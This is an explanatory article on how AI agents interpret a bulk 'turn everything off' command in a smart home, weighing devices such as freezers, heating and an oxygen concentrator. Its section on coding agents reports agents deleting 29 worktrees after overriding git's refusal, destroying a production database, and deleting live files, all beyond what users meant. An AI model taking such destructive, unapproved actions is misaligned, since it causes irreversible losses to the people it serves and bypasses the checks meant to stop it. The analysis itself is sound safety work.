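# "Turn everything off": how an AI agent should handle one command to many devices of unequal importance

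## One command, many devices: what is at stake

"Turn everything off" is a bulk command, a single instruction to a group of devices that the speaker doesn't name individually. Voice assistants have handled small versions of it for years, such as "turn off the downstairs lights". AI agents built on language models now handle it too, and they can control more devices and have more freedom in how they carry out the command. The devices in a home differ greatly in importance. If a lamp goes off by mistake, someone has to walk to the switch, but "everything" also includes devices that keep food frozen or supply a patient with oxygen.

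The example home is an imaginary household on a night of hard frost. An agent runs the house and can control eleven things in it: the lamps, a television, a space heater, an oven, a freezer in the garage, a desktop computer partway through a long job, the central heating, the router, an alarm with a camera, an oxygen concentrator that one resident uses overnight, and a smart plug named only "Plug 3". The space heater, freezer, computer, router and concentrator also run off smart plugs, which have sensible names. Late in the evening somebody says "turn everything off" and adds nothing.

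Read literally, the command covers all eleven devices, and owners of real assistants have reported whole-home commands that reached devices they never had in mind. This speaker is very unlikely to want all eleven off tonight, but it is hard to say exactly which ones they do want off.

### How a sentence becomes a set of switches

Home Assistant, an open-source program that many households use as their central controller, is a useful example because its developers document how its parts fit together. It keeps a registry of the devices it knows about. According to Home Assistant's *Device registry*, each entry holds the device's name, room, manufacturer, model, serial number and any labels the owner has attached. The entry also identifies any hub that relays messages to the device. Each device has one or more "entities", which a command can switch or read. Home Assistant's *Grouping your assets*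 gives the example of a smart plug with energy monitoring, which is one device with two entities, a switch and a sensor. Owners can direct a command to a room, a floor, a label or a group they have created.

A voice assistant or AI agent can see and control only the devices in the registry that are exposed to it. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* says the exposure setting exists because a voice command might otherwise operate a lock or garage door by accident. According to Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist*, exposure is opt-in, so the assistant can't reach any device until the owner exposes it.

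Users have reported otherwise on the project's forum. In *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood expected the defaults to leave out door locks but found that they had exposed one lock and not another. *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* describes more than 300 entities exposed to a language model by default. Two forum posts don't establish how common this is, and settings differ between installations. Still, an agent's designer can't safely assume that every exposed device was exposed deliberately.

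The language model can switch devices only through the controller. The controller sends it the user's sentence, information about the exposed entities, and a set of tools, which are functions the model can call by name. When the model calls a tool, the controller executes the call and sends back the result, including whether the call failed. This repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes its answer. In sample code from Home Assistant, this loop runs for at most ten rounds per request.

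In Home Assistant's *Built-in intents*, the turn-off operation takes up to five details: a name, a room, a floor, a "domain" (a broad kind, such as light or switch) and a narrower device class. The documentation lists the usual combinations, such as a room plus a domain for "kitchen lights", but none of them covers the whole house. So the model will probably have to break "everything" into narrower calls, and its choice of calls affects what goes off. If it goes room by room turning off lights, the smart plugs stay on, but if it turns off switches instead, the freezer, the concentrator and Plug 3 go off.

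*SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in simulated homes of up to 135 devices, sets out the same arrangement formally. At each moment the home is

H = (R, D, φ, X, S)

where R is the set of rooms, D the set of devices, φ the map from each device to its room, X the current state of every device, and S the services each device accepts, such as "turn off" or "set temperature". An action names one device, one of its services and any arguments, and it moves the home from one state to the next. "Turn everything off" becomes a sequence of such actions, one for every target, a target being a device that the command is applied to.

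The simulator rejects an action if the device lacks the requested service or the arguments are out of range. *PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated home with a similar check, where a command fails and changes nothing if the device's current state rules it out. Such checks catch impossible commands, but they would still let an agent cut the power to a freezer, and none of the five terms in H records what depends on a device staying on.

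Home Assistant attaches safety information to its tools. A developer can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive (able to change or remove something that already exists), as safe to repeat, or as reaching outside the system, and a tool with no markings is treated as the least safe kind. But the markings apply to the whole tool, and the model uses the same tool to turn off a lamp and an oxygen concentrator, so both calls carry the same markings.

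### What a smart plug hides

Matter is the industry standard that lets smart-home products from different makers work together. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025) defines a smart plug as a device that "provides power to another device that is plugged into it" and can switch that power. The definition doesn't specify what the other device is. The specification also gives the plug the lighting version of the on/off control, and it recommends adding a brightness control so that the plug behaves consistently in a group with dimmable lights. These choices suggest that the specification was written with a lamp in mind.

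The registry doesn't fill the gap, because a plug's "manufacturer" and "model" fields describe only the plug. No field records what it powers or how much that matters, which leaves whatever the owner typed in, such as "Coffee machine", a plug name Home Assistant gives as an example. Google's system also lets the owner choose a device type. *Customize smart plug or smart switch voice commands with device type* describes this setting, which makes a plug marked "Light" come on when somebody says "turn on the lights". This helps only while the setting is accurate. If the owner later moves the plug from a lamp to a freezer and forgets to change the setting, the system will treat the freezer as a light.

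Power strips add another problem. Home Assistant can register each outlet on a strip as a "child device", with a name like "Outlet 1" and no manufacturer or model of its own. A command sent to the strip reaches every outlet.

A plug that measures power can help identify a device, since a load that draws current in bursts all day and night is probably a compressor. But power use is only weak evidence of importance, because a refrigerator draws about the same power whether it holds insulin or beer.

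Devices other than plugs also cause trouble when they are assigned the wrong type. Home Assistant's advice to owners gives the example of a main water valve registered as an ordinary switch. The owner will notice that "open the main valve" doesn't work, but may not notice that a command to turn off all the switches now includes the water supply.

### Which appliances accept "off" at all

Appliances with Matter built in differ from appliances on plugs because the standard specifies controls for each type of appliance. The table gives the on/off control for some of the types in version 1.4.2, from July 2025.

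| Device type | On/off control |
| --- | --- |
| Smart plug | Required |
| Color lamp | Required |
| Television | Required |
| Room air conditioner | Required |
| Pump | Required |
| Speaker | Required, but "off" means mute |
| Cooktop | "Off" required, "on" barred |
| Dishwasher, laundry dryer | Optional |
| Oven | None of its own (it may contain a cooktop) |
| Refrigerator or freezer | None listed |

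Later versions probably change this little, because version 1.5 introduced cameras and version 1.6 added no new categories, according to matter-smarthome's *Matter 1.6*.

The Connectivity Standards Alliance notes that rules in some regions permit only two remote commands for a non-induction cooktop, one to turn the whole cooktop off and one to read its temperature setting. The off command is allowed for people who leave home with the cooktop still on. Matter therefore has an "off only" feature. According to the matter.js documentation, a device with this feature must accept "off" and must not accept "on" or "toggle".

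A Matter freezer is at the other extreme. It has a temperature setting but no listed command for switching it off, so "turn everything off" should not affect it. The freezer in the example home is an older, ordinary one with almost no electronics, and it is at risk because the command will switch off the smart plug that powers it.

"Off" does different things on different devices. A room air conditioner stops running but still responds to queries over the network and can be turned back on. In Home Assistant, turning off a "cover", a category that includes blinds and garage doors, closes it. A smart plug cuts power to the appliance, which has the same effect as pulling its cord out of the wall.

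### Severity, speed and reversibility

The eleven devices differ in consequence, which is the harm that follows if the agent wrongly switches one of them. Consequence varies in severity (how bad the harm gets), speed (how fast it builds up), and reversibility (whether anyone can undo it afterwards).

Food storage shows why the definition needs to include speed. The US Department of Agriculture advises that an unopened refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours without power. A full freezer with its door shut holds its temperature for about 48 hours, or about 24 if it is half full. If an agent turns both off by mistake at 11 p.m. and somebody notices at 7 a.m., the perishable food in the refrigerator is ruined but the food in the freezer is unharmed. The same mistake just before a two-week holiday ruins both. The freezer's slow warming protects the food only if somebody notices in time,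 which is less likely when the freezer is in a garage.

The oxygen concentrator allows much less time. It draws in room air and removes the nitrogen, so the oxygen supply stops when the motor does. How quickly harm follows depends on how much oxygen the patient needs. For some it takes only minutes, and this patient is asleep. Concentrators usually have a power-failure alarm, which is a safeguard if it works and somebody hears it. The US Food and Drug Administration urges people who rely on powered medical devices at home to have a backup plan for outages, and patients on concentrators commonly keep a cylinder in reserve.

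| Device | If wrongly switched off | How fast | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamps | Darkness, perhaps a stumble | At once | Yes |
| Television | A missed program | At once | Yes |
| Space heater | A cold room | Under an hour | Yes |
| Oven | A half-cooked meal | Minutes | Usually, by hand |
| Freezer | Spoiled food | A day or two | Only before it thaws |
| Desktop computer | Work lost since the last save | At once | No |
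| Central heating, in frost | A cold house, then frozen pipes | Hours | Not once a pipe bursts |
| Router | No internet or remote control | At once | Yes, by hand |
| Alarm and camera | A break-in that nobody detects | Only if one happens | Not the missing footage |
| Oxygen concentrator | Falling blood oxygen | Minutes, for some patients | Only if somebody acts in time |
| Plug 3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

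A device can rank high on one of the three features and low on another. Turning off the computer does modest harm, but the job it was running is lost immediately, and turning it back on won't recover it. Turning off the freezer puts more at risk but leaves a day to fix the mistake. An agent that ranked devices by severity alone would get these two wrong.

Turning a device back on remotely also doesn't always work. When power returns to a plug, a lamp with a mechanical switch lights up again, but many appliances with electronic buttons stay off until a person presses start. A cooktop with the off-only feature is designed to prevent remote starts, even though this inconveniences someone whose cooking was interrupted.

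Switching off the router may remove the means of undoing the whole command. In the example home, the router is on a smart plug, a setup people sometimes use so that they can restart it from their phones. If that plug gets its Wi-Fi from the router, it loses its connection when it cuts the power, and no "on" command can reach it. The other Wi-Fi plugs lose their connection too, including the concentrator's. If the language model runs in a distant data center, as many do, the agent can no longer receive a request to undo the command.

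The order of the calls also matters. If the router is fourth in a sequence of eleven, the later calls may never arrive and the model may never receive the error messages. The household would then have some devices off and others still on, with no report of which. The registry could help a little, since it records when a device depends on a hub, but it doesn't record that the agent's own connection depends on the plug named "Router".

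### "Off" is not always the safe direction

People who design machinery often treat "off" as the safe state, and for a space heater it is. A heater left off by mistake makes a room chilly, but one left on in an empty room, too close to a curtain, can start a fire. For the freezer and the concentrator, being off is the greater danger. With "Turn everything on", the risk comes instead from devices like the heater. The command does the freezer no harm, but it lights the oven with nobody in the kitchen.

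Matter's device types build in some of this distinction. A cooktop accepts only "off", and a freezer has no "off" command. But a smart plug accepts both "on" and "off" whatever is plugged into it, so the distinction is lost for most of the devices in the example home where it matters.

Knowing the kind of appliance also isn't enough to tell whether it is safer on or off. The space heater and the central heating both make heat, but while turning off the space heater is the cautious choice tonight, turning off the central heating could freeze the pipes, which wouldn't be a risk in July.

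The agent therefore can't apply one fixed rule whenever it is unsure about a device. Switching off every doubtful device would endanger the patient. Leaving them all alone is better on most nights, but missing a device the speaker meant to include is also an error. The oven would stay on, for example, if the speaker gave the command on the way out the door and was counting on the agent to turn it off.

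### What the command leaves out

The command is underspecified because it doesn't say which devices the speaker means, and the agent needs to know that to act. Underspecification is different from ambiguity. "Turn off the heater" is ambiguous in a house with a space heater and a water heater, because it has two complete readings, and the agent can settle which one is meant by asking a question with two possible answers. "Everything" has one clear meaning, but the speaker hasn't stated the limit on its range. Eleven devices allow 2,048 different sets of targets, and although most of those are implausible, a good number are reasonable.

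A misheard command is a different problem. If the speaker said "turn everything off in here" and the microphone lost the last two words, the speaker specified the room but the agent didn't hear it. Repeating the command back would expose that mistake. But if the speaker said only "turn everything off", they will answer "yes", and the agent still won't know whether they meant to include the freezer.

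An agent given this underspecified command can respond in five ways. It can obey literally and switch off every device it controls. It can infer which devices the speaker meant from the hour, the household's habits and what each device does, and switch off only those. It can ask a clarifying question before acting, which is worthwhile if the likely mistake would be worse than the interruption. It can choose partial execution, switching off the lamps and the television and telling the speaker that it left the other devices alone. Or it can refuse, either through abstention, because it isn't confident enough of what the request means, or because the owner has already drawn up an exemption list of devices that bulk commands do not touch.

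## Reports of whole-home commands going wrong

Most of the evidence about bulk commands failing in homes comes from owners' posts on support forums. A good post includes the spoken command, the devices that switched and sometimes a log, which is enough to show that a failure happens and often how. These posts can't show how often failures happen, because people post when something breaks and nobody counts the times "turn everything off" did what the speaker wanted. When a post does give a figure, it is one household's impression, like the guess of about 3% for accidental "all lights" commands in *Disable "All Lights" actions?*.

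The posts also overrepresent failures that people notice and can trace. People notice when thirty lights come on at night, but a plug that switches off behind a freezer makes no sound, and the owner may later think the freezer broke.

The reported failures have five main causes: the assistant took the words literally, applied them to the wrong area, misheard them, acted on the words of someone who wasn't giving an order or shouldn't have been able to give one, or treated a device as the wrong type. Some cases have two of these causes.

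### Literal obedience

In May 2025 an owner of TP-Link smart plugs asked the company for a way to exclude some devices from bulk commands. According to *Feature request* (2025), telling Google's assistant to "turn off EVERYTHING" also cut the power to devices like a desktop PC. The owner doesn't describe a particular occasion or any lost work, so the post is better evidence of how the problem happens than of the harm it causes. Another owner, who kept a rack of servers on a smart plug, warned fellow Home Assistant users that "turn off everything" shut down the rack.

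"Turn everything on" causes problems too. One Home Assistant user complained that it set off sirens and smoke detectors and started the whole-house fans with the windows closed. Running those fans without open windows can pull exhaust gases back down a flue. A second user regularly turned on all the switches at once, then added an outdoor siren to the house, and the same command began to sound the siren. A bulk command that has worked for a year can become unsafe when the devices in the home change.

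These people all said "everything" or "all" and meant fewer devices than that. The assistant got the words right, so better speech recognition would not have helped any of them.

### The wrong area

A user called thanghungkhi (2023) had Google speakers in several separate locations, each with its own rooms. Saying "Hey Google, turn off everything" in one location turned off the devices in all the others too. This is worse than the same mistake inside one house, because the user can't see what has happened and there may be nobody at the other locations to turn things back on. The user had told the system where each speaker was, but the assistant didn't use that information to limit "everything" to one location.

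Owners who try to define "everything" themselves can run into the opposite problem. In *Turn off Everything*, beninsteon describes setting up Alexa so that "everything" ran a program that turned off one room. That definition didn't carry over when the household switched to Google's assistant, which answered the same phrase with "OK, turning off X devices" and switched off every device it could reach, one after another. "Lights", "devices" and "things" had the same effect. The owner had exposed only some of the devices to Google, which limited the damage.

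In *"off" triggers intent "name: HassTurnOff"*, a Home Assistant user reported that saying just "off", in German, turned off every light in the home. The post includes output from the program that matches sentences to operations, which shows the turn-off operation with its domain set to "light". The field that should hold the spoken word behind that setting is blank. So the software supplied "light" itself and, with no room or name to narrow the command, applied it to every light.

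People who replied disagreed about whether this was a fault. One said lights were a sensible guess because people switch them most often. The owner thought a lone "off" should do nothing, and called acting on a single word without context "a bit dangerous". The behavior disappeared between the August 2023 and February 2024 versions. Google's assistant can also fill in missing details, according to a reply in *Google Assistant -- Accidentally Turning Off All Lights*, which describes a speaker in a room with no smart devices applying "lights on" to the whole house.

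### Misheard, overheard and spoken by a child

The most serious household case with a reasonably clear cause is in *Help troubleshoot ZTS-110 thermostats*. The owner woke up cold on a snowy morning in New Hampshire. All three thermostats, one per floor, had turned off within about a second of each other at 9:33 the evening before. The power and internet had stayed on, and the only source listed in the event log was "device", which didn't help explain the shutdown.

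Another forum member asked about voice assistants. The owner thought they had disconnected Google's assistant from the thermostats' system a few weeks earlier, but checked the voice history and found a recording of the command "turn on Let Dogs Out". After listening to it, the owner said it sounded exactly like "turn all thermostats off".

It then happened again. This time the owner explained both nights differently, saying that somebody had given a wrong command and then tried to cancel it mid-sentence. The two accounts don't fit together well, so the exact mishearing is uncertain. But the recording indicates that an unintended voice command turned off all the heating in a house in winter, and that nobody knew until morning. The owner reports no damage beyond the cold. The eventual fix was to unlink Google from the thermostats' system, this time permanently.

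Speech recognition can also get every word right when someone is only quoting a command. One owner was telling his wife about a child who had said "Hey Google, turn on everything", and forgot to disguise the first two words, so the smart speaker in the room responded. Several alarms went off, all the televisions came on, and various scripts and scenes (saved settings for groups of devices) ran at once. A game console and a streaming box then competed for one television, which switched between its two inputs about once a second. A system that recognized people by voice would still have accepted the command, because the owner was an authorized adult.

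The wrong person can also give a real command. A parent who runs Home Assistant heard their child say "turn off the computers in this house" and thought it was harmless, because the assistant had no way to switch off a computer. Soon various things in the house stopped working. The parent had given the assistant control of AdGuard, a program that filters the network's DNS lookups (which turn website names into addresses), and the assistant had switched off all of AdGuard's settings, including the custom addresses that the family's own servers depended on.

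This failure has at least two causes. A child gave an order that affected the whole network, and the assistant applied the word "computers" to settings in a piece of software. A parent also heard the command and considered it, but misjudged it because they had forgotten what the assistant could control. Human supervision is weaker when the supervisor doesn't remember the device list.

Amazon doesn't present it as a fault that anyone speaking to Alexa can operate the products connected to it. Its *Safety Information for Using Smart Home Devices with Alexa* tells owners about this and suggests they turn off the microphones when they go out.

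### Devices treated as the wrong type

An assistant asked to turn on lights sometimes also switches on a plug that powers something else. In the forum post *HELP! My Google Homes have Gone Senile!!!!*, DB_Pita describes running lights, heaters and fans from smart outlets. The command "Turn on the Light" got the answer "Ok, turning on 3 outlets". DB_Pita doesn't say whether a heater was plugged into one of the three, but it could have been. A volunteer on the forum suspected that Google's system had listed the outlets as lights.

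Correct labels don't always prevent this. The owner in *Plug acting like a light* had a fan on a plug that Alexa correctly listed as a plug. By the owner's rough estimate from memory, asking for "living room lights" still started the fan about four times in ten, and a morning routine for the same lights started it about ten times in fifty. The routine presumably ran with nobody speaking, so mishearing can't explain those failures. The trouble stopped when the owner removed the fan from the "living room" group. Another user had fixed the same fault on about a dozen devices by changing each one's type to "light", saving it, and changing it back. That suggests the type shown on the screen differed from the type the system acted on.

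Another report is more alarming, but its cause is less clear. In *Alexa "All Lights Off" command triggers an ISY "All Lights Off"*, Schlyguy describes a home controller with about 200 devices, only ten of which were shared with Alexa. "All lights off" switched off all 200, including the bathroom fans and the coffee machine, and closed the main water valve. Schlyguy thought the controller might have turned Alexa's request into a single "all lights off" broadcast to every device. If so, sharing only ten devices with Alexa would not have protected the rest, because the controller expanded the command after receiving it. But three weeks later the shut-offs were still happening a couple of times a week, and Schlyguy had begun to suspect faulty hardware. The voice command may have been only one trigger, or a coincidence.

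### Food, fish, medical equipment and heating

There seems to be no documented case of a bulk command spoiling a freezer full of food, killing aquarium fish or cutting off medical equipment. People have reported near misses, worries and unexplained shut-offs.

The closest freezer case dates from December 2024, when the smart plugs on two fridges and a freezer all turned off at 2 a.m. (redlopa, 2024, *Auto firmware update calamity?*). The owner noticed in time and lost no food. The owner first blamed a software update, but a TP-Link representative suggested that a linked service such as Alexa might have sent an "off" command to all the devices or to one room. A command to one room fits the evidence fairly well, since Alexa controlled all three plugs, they were all in the kitchen, and identical plugs elsewhere in the house stayed on. But a voice command at 2 a.m. would be unusual, and nobody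 found a record of one. The thread ended without an answer.

The owner had set the plugs to come back on after a power cut and expected that to protect the food. But the setting only covers power cuts, so a plug that receives an "off" command stays off. The same limitation applies in many homes.

The other searches for serious harm lead to even thinner material:

- In *Stop remote operation*, an owner worries about switching off a garage freezer by accident through Alexa. It hadn't happened.
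- In *Ideas as to why power strip keeps shutting off?*, the power strip under a fish tank went off twice in two days. One shut-off came at 5:18 a.m. with everyone asleep, and the owner ruled out a voice command.
- In *CPaP integration?*, a man with sleep apnea plans to put his CPAP machine, which keeps the airway open during sleep, on a smart plug. He notes that it must never shut off while he's using it. Another member warns him that switches on that system occasionally turn on or off for no known reason.

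Most of these owners, and of the ones who had a PC and a server rack on plugs, had no use for the switch. They wanted to measure electricity or, in the CPAP user's case, to detect when the machine was running, but the plugs could also cut the power. If that pattern is common, smart plugs will tend to let an agent turn off important appliances, because the appliances people like to monitor are the ones that run all day.

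Official records add little, and none of the entries described here involves a bulk command. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, has an entry from November 2017 in which an Alexa device played loud music early in the morning while its owner was away, and police broke in to turn it off. Its other Alexa entries are mainly about recordings and children's privacy. It also reproduces a US recall notice for the Nest Protect smoke alarm, whose maker disabled a hand-wave feature that could stop the alarm from sounding. A case with medical equipment would be more likely to appear in the Food and Drug Administration's reports on device failures, which may include one. If the family thought the machine had simply failed, though, the case might not appear in any record.

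Loss of heating has caused documented harm, though mostly for reasons other than a whole-home command. IBTimes UK's *Nest not working* describes a faulty software update that left Nest owners without heat on a very cold day, some of them afraid of burst pipes. In Freezingtodeath's *Nest thermostat almost killed my dog*, a Canadian owner blames an automatic energy-saving setting for letting the house fall to about 4°C, and reports a $3,000 bill to save a dog from hypothermia. An agent that wrongly turned off the heating could cause the same harm.

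Google's *Thermostat safety temperatures* explains that a Nest thermostat starts the heating when the house gets cold enough, even if somebody has set it to "off", and that this protection is on by default. In the example home, it would probably keep the pipes from freezing if the agent turned off the thermostat, but not if the agent cut the power to the boiler.

### What coding agents have deleted

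Nearly all of these household reports concern older voice assistants that match sentences to fixed operations. For agents built on language models, the best-documented losses come from software, where developers ask an agent to "clean up" a group of files or servers and it destroys something valuable. Files differ from appliances in important ways, but in both cases the user names a group and leaves the agent to work out what belongs to it.

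In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (2026), Alexandre Gaubert, a developer at the software company Mergify, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Code to remove one outdated worktree, a separate working folder for a piece of code. Claude Code removed it, then offered to clean up "the ones you don't need anymore". Gaubert answered "Yeah go ahead", expecting it to pick out the stale ones and perhaps show him a list. It deleted all 29, including unfinished work that he had saved nowhere else.

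Git, the program that manages these folders, normally refuses to delete one with unsaved changes. The agent had to override that refusal for the first folder, and it kept the override for the rest. Gaubert thinks the agent took his words literally, but that seems too generous, because even read literally, the offer he accepted covered only the folders he no longer needed.

In the second case the agent had the wrong list. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes how he lost the database behind his online courses in February 2026. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and keeps a "state file" of everything it manages. That file was still on his old computer, and without it Terraform started building duplicates of what already existed, so he told Claude Code to delete only the duplicates. While it was working, he gave it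 the old state file for comparison. The agent loaded the file as the current one, and then decided that a single "destroy" command would be simpler than deleting items individually.

"Destroy" applies to everything in the state file rather than to named targets, and the file now listed the real system. The command deleted two and a half years of student work and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) traced the root cause to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands at all.

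The third case, from September 2026, resembles the smart-plug problem. A developer had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the live files alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that the test area contained 614 folders that were links to the live files. When the agent cleaned up the test area, it followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* also reports the case. Both articles rely on one Reddit post that has since been deleted, so the evidence is weaker than for the other two cases.

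Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a smaller example, recorded by the company itself rather than reported by an unhappy customer. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. This is the same mistake as turning off the devices in an owner's other locations.

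Similar mistakes could happen in a home. A plug that looks like it controls a lamp may power a freezer, just as a folder that looks like a disposable copy may lead to live files, so the agent has to check what the plug powers. Grigorev's state file served the same purpose as a device registry, and an agent with an outdated registry could make the same kind of mistake if the owner has moved plugs around. Gaubert's loss shows why an agent shouldn't treat a user's approval to switch off one doubtful device as approval for the next. An agent would need much less than 103 seconds to switch off eleven devices, so nobody in the example home could count on interrupting it.

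The analogy is weaker on two points. A home agent can usually use only the operations its controller offers, while a coding agent can write its own commands, so a home agent has fewer ways to do something nobody anticipated. Switching a device on or off is also usually easier to reverse than deleting files, and Gaubert never got his unfinished work back. In the example home, the desktop computer is the device most like his folders.

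## The case for doing exactly what was said

An agent that switches off every device it can reach has advantages over one that decides for itself what "everything" covers, despite the many reports of whole-home commands going wrong.

### Authority, predictability and speed

The devices belong to the household, and the speaker chose the broadest word available. They could have said "the lights" or "the lights and the television", or named an exception. Google's *Control your home devices by voice* gives the example "Turn off all lights except for the living room", and Google's *Gemini for Home* describes support for exceptions as "a huge user request". The speaker had easy ways to ask for less and didn't use them, so an agent that leaves the freezer on has arguably overruled them.

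A fixed rule is also easier to learn. If "everything" always means every connected device, people can predict what the command will do and check whether it worked. If the agent makes its own exceptions, the result may depend on the time of day, the device names and the version of the model. In the forum thread that beninsteon started, one user wanted Google to match the words literally before adding its own interpretations. Another preferred Alexa, whose "dumber actions are so much smarter", and complained that Google doesn't disclose during setup what it will do. A third user was happy with Google.

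People notice this most when a familiar phrase stops working. *Smart Switches not working with Alexa PLUS* (2025) describes an owner who had a group of switches, plugs and bulbs called "all the lights" and turned it off by voice every night. After Amazon moved the owner to Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on language models, most of the switches stopped responding to that command, though they still responded to the name of their room. Android Authority described similar problems among Google users, some of whom found that a command for the lights in one room switched the whole house. These may have been bugs rather than freer interpretation, but either way people could no longer rely on phrases they had learned.

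An agent that makes exceptions can leave on a device the speaker needed off. People often say "everything" because they can't list the devices or don't want to. Somebody leaving for two weeks wants the oven and the space heater off without checking each one. Somebody who smells burning plastic may not know which appliance is causing it, so "everything" is the most exact instruction they can give. If the agent skips Plug 3 because it doesn't know what the plug powers, it may leave the burning device on.

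In an emergency, asking a clarifying question or investigating before acting delays the response. *SMH-Bench* describes a model that was allowed ten calls to prepare a room for guests. It used one call to find four lights and six more to inspect individual devices, then ran out after adjusting a single light. During a fire, an agent that behaved this way would be worse than one that took the command literally.

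The emergency argument is weaker for products people can buy now, though. Google tells people who connect its Gemini phone app to their homes that the controls are "for convenience only" and warns them not to rely on Gemini where someone could get hurt if a device fails to start or stop. Someone who smells burning would do better to cut the power at the breaker than to talk to a speaker that might mishear them.

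### Literal rules in working software

Home Assistant has an action that turns off lights, switches, fans and other types of entity together. According to Home Assistant's *Generic turn off*, people commonly use it for a single "everything off" step when they leave home or go to bed. Its only setting is the list of targets, and it skips an entity only if entities of that type can't be turned off. It would therefore skip a temperature sensor but cut the power to a freezer's smart plug.

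This action is literal in a limited sense, because it never has to interpret the word "everything". The owner must make the difficult decision beforehand, choosing the targets by entity, device, room, floor or label, and the action then switches off exactly those. Home Assistant's built-in voice commands, by contrast, reject a request aimed at every device at once.

*SMH-Bench* instructs the models it tests not to assume that a command covers all devices of one type in the home unless the user says something like "whole home", "entire house" or "all". Strictly, this rule only limits what a model may do when such a word is missing, but the scoring treats the word as an order to include every device. One sample task is to set all the lights in the home to 30% brightness and the warmest color. The model passes only if every light ends up that way, so it would fail if it left a night-light in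 a child's bedroom unchanged.

That is a reasonable way to score a command about lights, where the worst outcome is a room that is too dark. It gives much less support for taking "turn everything off" literally. "Everything" covers devices of every type, and the rule is worded for "all devices of the same type".

### What commercial assistants do with "everything"

Google Assistant, the older of Google's two home assistants in use, seems to take "everything" literally. Vera, which makes home controllers, lists "Hey Google, turn off everything" as a command its customers can use. The forum posts by beninsteon and thanghungkhi also describe Google's assistant switching off every device it could reach.

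The newer assistant is Gemini for Home, which runs on Google's Gemini language models and which Google still described as "early access" in June 2026. Google's list of voice commands for it includes "Turn off all the lights" but has no command for "everything", and users turn plugs and switches on or off by name. *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home* (Alexander, 2026), a set of sample commands from a Google product manager, doesn't have one either. People are probably most likely to say "turn everything off" when leaving the house or going to bed, but the sample for leaving names the lights, the garage door and the robot vacuum, and one bedtime sample names the lights, the thermostat and the living room television.

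Google has also narrowed similar commands. Google (2026) announced on March 2 that "turn off the kitchen" now affects only the lights there. Requests about a room no longer include devices that the owner hasn't assigned to any room, and "turn off all lights" affects only the current home. According to Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements*, feedback from early users drove these changes. Limiting the command to one home should help people like thanghungkhi, whose command reached other locations, at least when they are turning off lights.

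A literalist would object that the kitchen change can leave appliances running. Somebody who says "turn off the kitchen" on the way out, thinking of the coffee maker, now turns off the lights and leaves the coffee maker on. If Gemini treats "everything" the same way, it will turn off the lights and leave the space heater running. That is a guess, since Google's lists don't cover the command. Google also releases changes every couple of weeks, so an answer that is correct now may soon be out of date.

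Even Google's older assistant doesn't carry out every command literally. Google doesn't let people disarm a security system by voice, so the alarm in the example home would probably stay armed whatever the speaker said.

The evidence on Alexa+ is more indirect. According to Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+*, it can carry out several requests from one sentence, and it adjusts the lights in response to a remark like "It's dark in this room". It can also tell the owner whether all the lights are off, even if they were never put in a group. Alexa+ can therefore work out a set of devices for itself, but this doesn't show whether it would include a freezer in "everything". Apple's Home app lets an owner save settings for several devices as a "scene" and run it by name through Siri. This works much like Home Assistant's list of targets, so it doesn't show how Siri would interpret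 a bare "everything" either.

No published test seems to compare the three assistants on this command. A household will have to try it to find out what its own assistant does, preferably with the freezer and the oxygen concentrator plugged directly into the wall rather than into smart plugs.

### The literal command in the example home

Suppose the agent in the example home takes the speaker at their word and switches off all eleven devices.

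| Device | Result tonight | Probably wanted? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lamps | The house goes dark | Yes |
| Television | It goes off | Yes |
| Space heater | The fire risk ends | Yes |
| Oven | It cools down | Yes |
| Freezer | It starts to warm, without a sound | No |
| Desktop computer | The long job is lost | No |
| Central heating | The house cools, and the pipes may freeze | No |
| Router | The household loses its internet connection | No |
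| Alarm and camera | Nothing watches the house | No |
| Oxygen concentrator | The sleeping patient's oxygen stops | No |
| Plug 3 | Unknown | Unknown |

The agent gets four devices right and six wrong, with Plug 3 undecided. An agent that ignored the command would have got those six right and the other four wrong. The serious risks would then have come from the space heater and the oven, which somebody going to bed might notice. Literal obedience therefore does worse than doing nothing on this night, although it would do better if everyone were leaving the house and nobody needed the concentrator.

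The literal rule also doesn't specify the order in which to turn the devices off. To obey completely, the agent has to switch off the router last so that the Wi-Fi plugs still receive their commands, which means even a literal agent needs some understanding of what the devices do.

### When the device list grows

The argument from predictability assumes that the speaker knows what is connected. In a home with three lamps and a television, they probably do, and literal obedience is hard to improve on. But households add devices, and assistants often gain control of them automatically. Connecting Google Home to the Gemini phone app gives the app access to every home and device the user's account can control, including, according to Google, any added or shared with them later.

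Suppose the speaker in the example home started saying "turn everything off" when only the lamps and the television were connected, and another resident later put the oxygen concentrator on a smart plug. The rule is still "every connected device", but its result has changed, as it did for the owner who added a siren. The speaker can predict what the command will do only by keeping track of a list that other people also change. That may be possible with eleven devices, but it isn't realistic for the forum user who had more than 300 entities exposed to a language model.

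The other arguments have the same problem. A speaker can say "except the concentrator" only if they remember that the agent controls it, and the devices they forget are the ones that most need an exception. Ownership is also a weak argument, because the person who depends on the concentrator is asleep and gave no command.

A literalist can reply that the agent understood the sentence correctly and that the fault is in the setup, because nobody should have let a voice command control an oxygen concentrator. Owners can already decide in advance what one command controls. Google's Routines can operate several devices in response to a phrase, and Amazon's *What Are Smart Home Groups?* explains how to combine different types of device in one group. The owner of the example home could make a list called "everything off" that contained the lamps, the television, the space heater and the oven. The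 agent could then follow the command literally every night without harming anyone.

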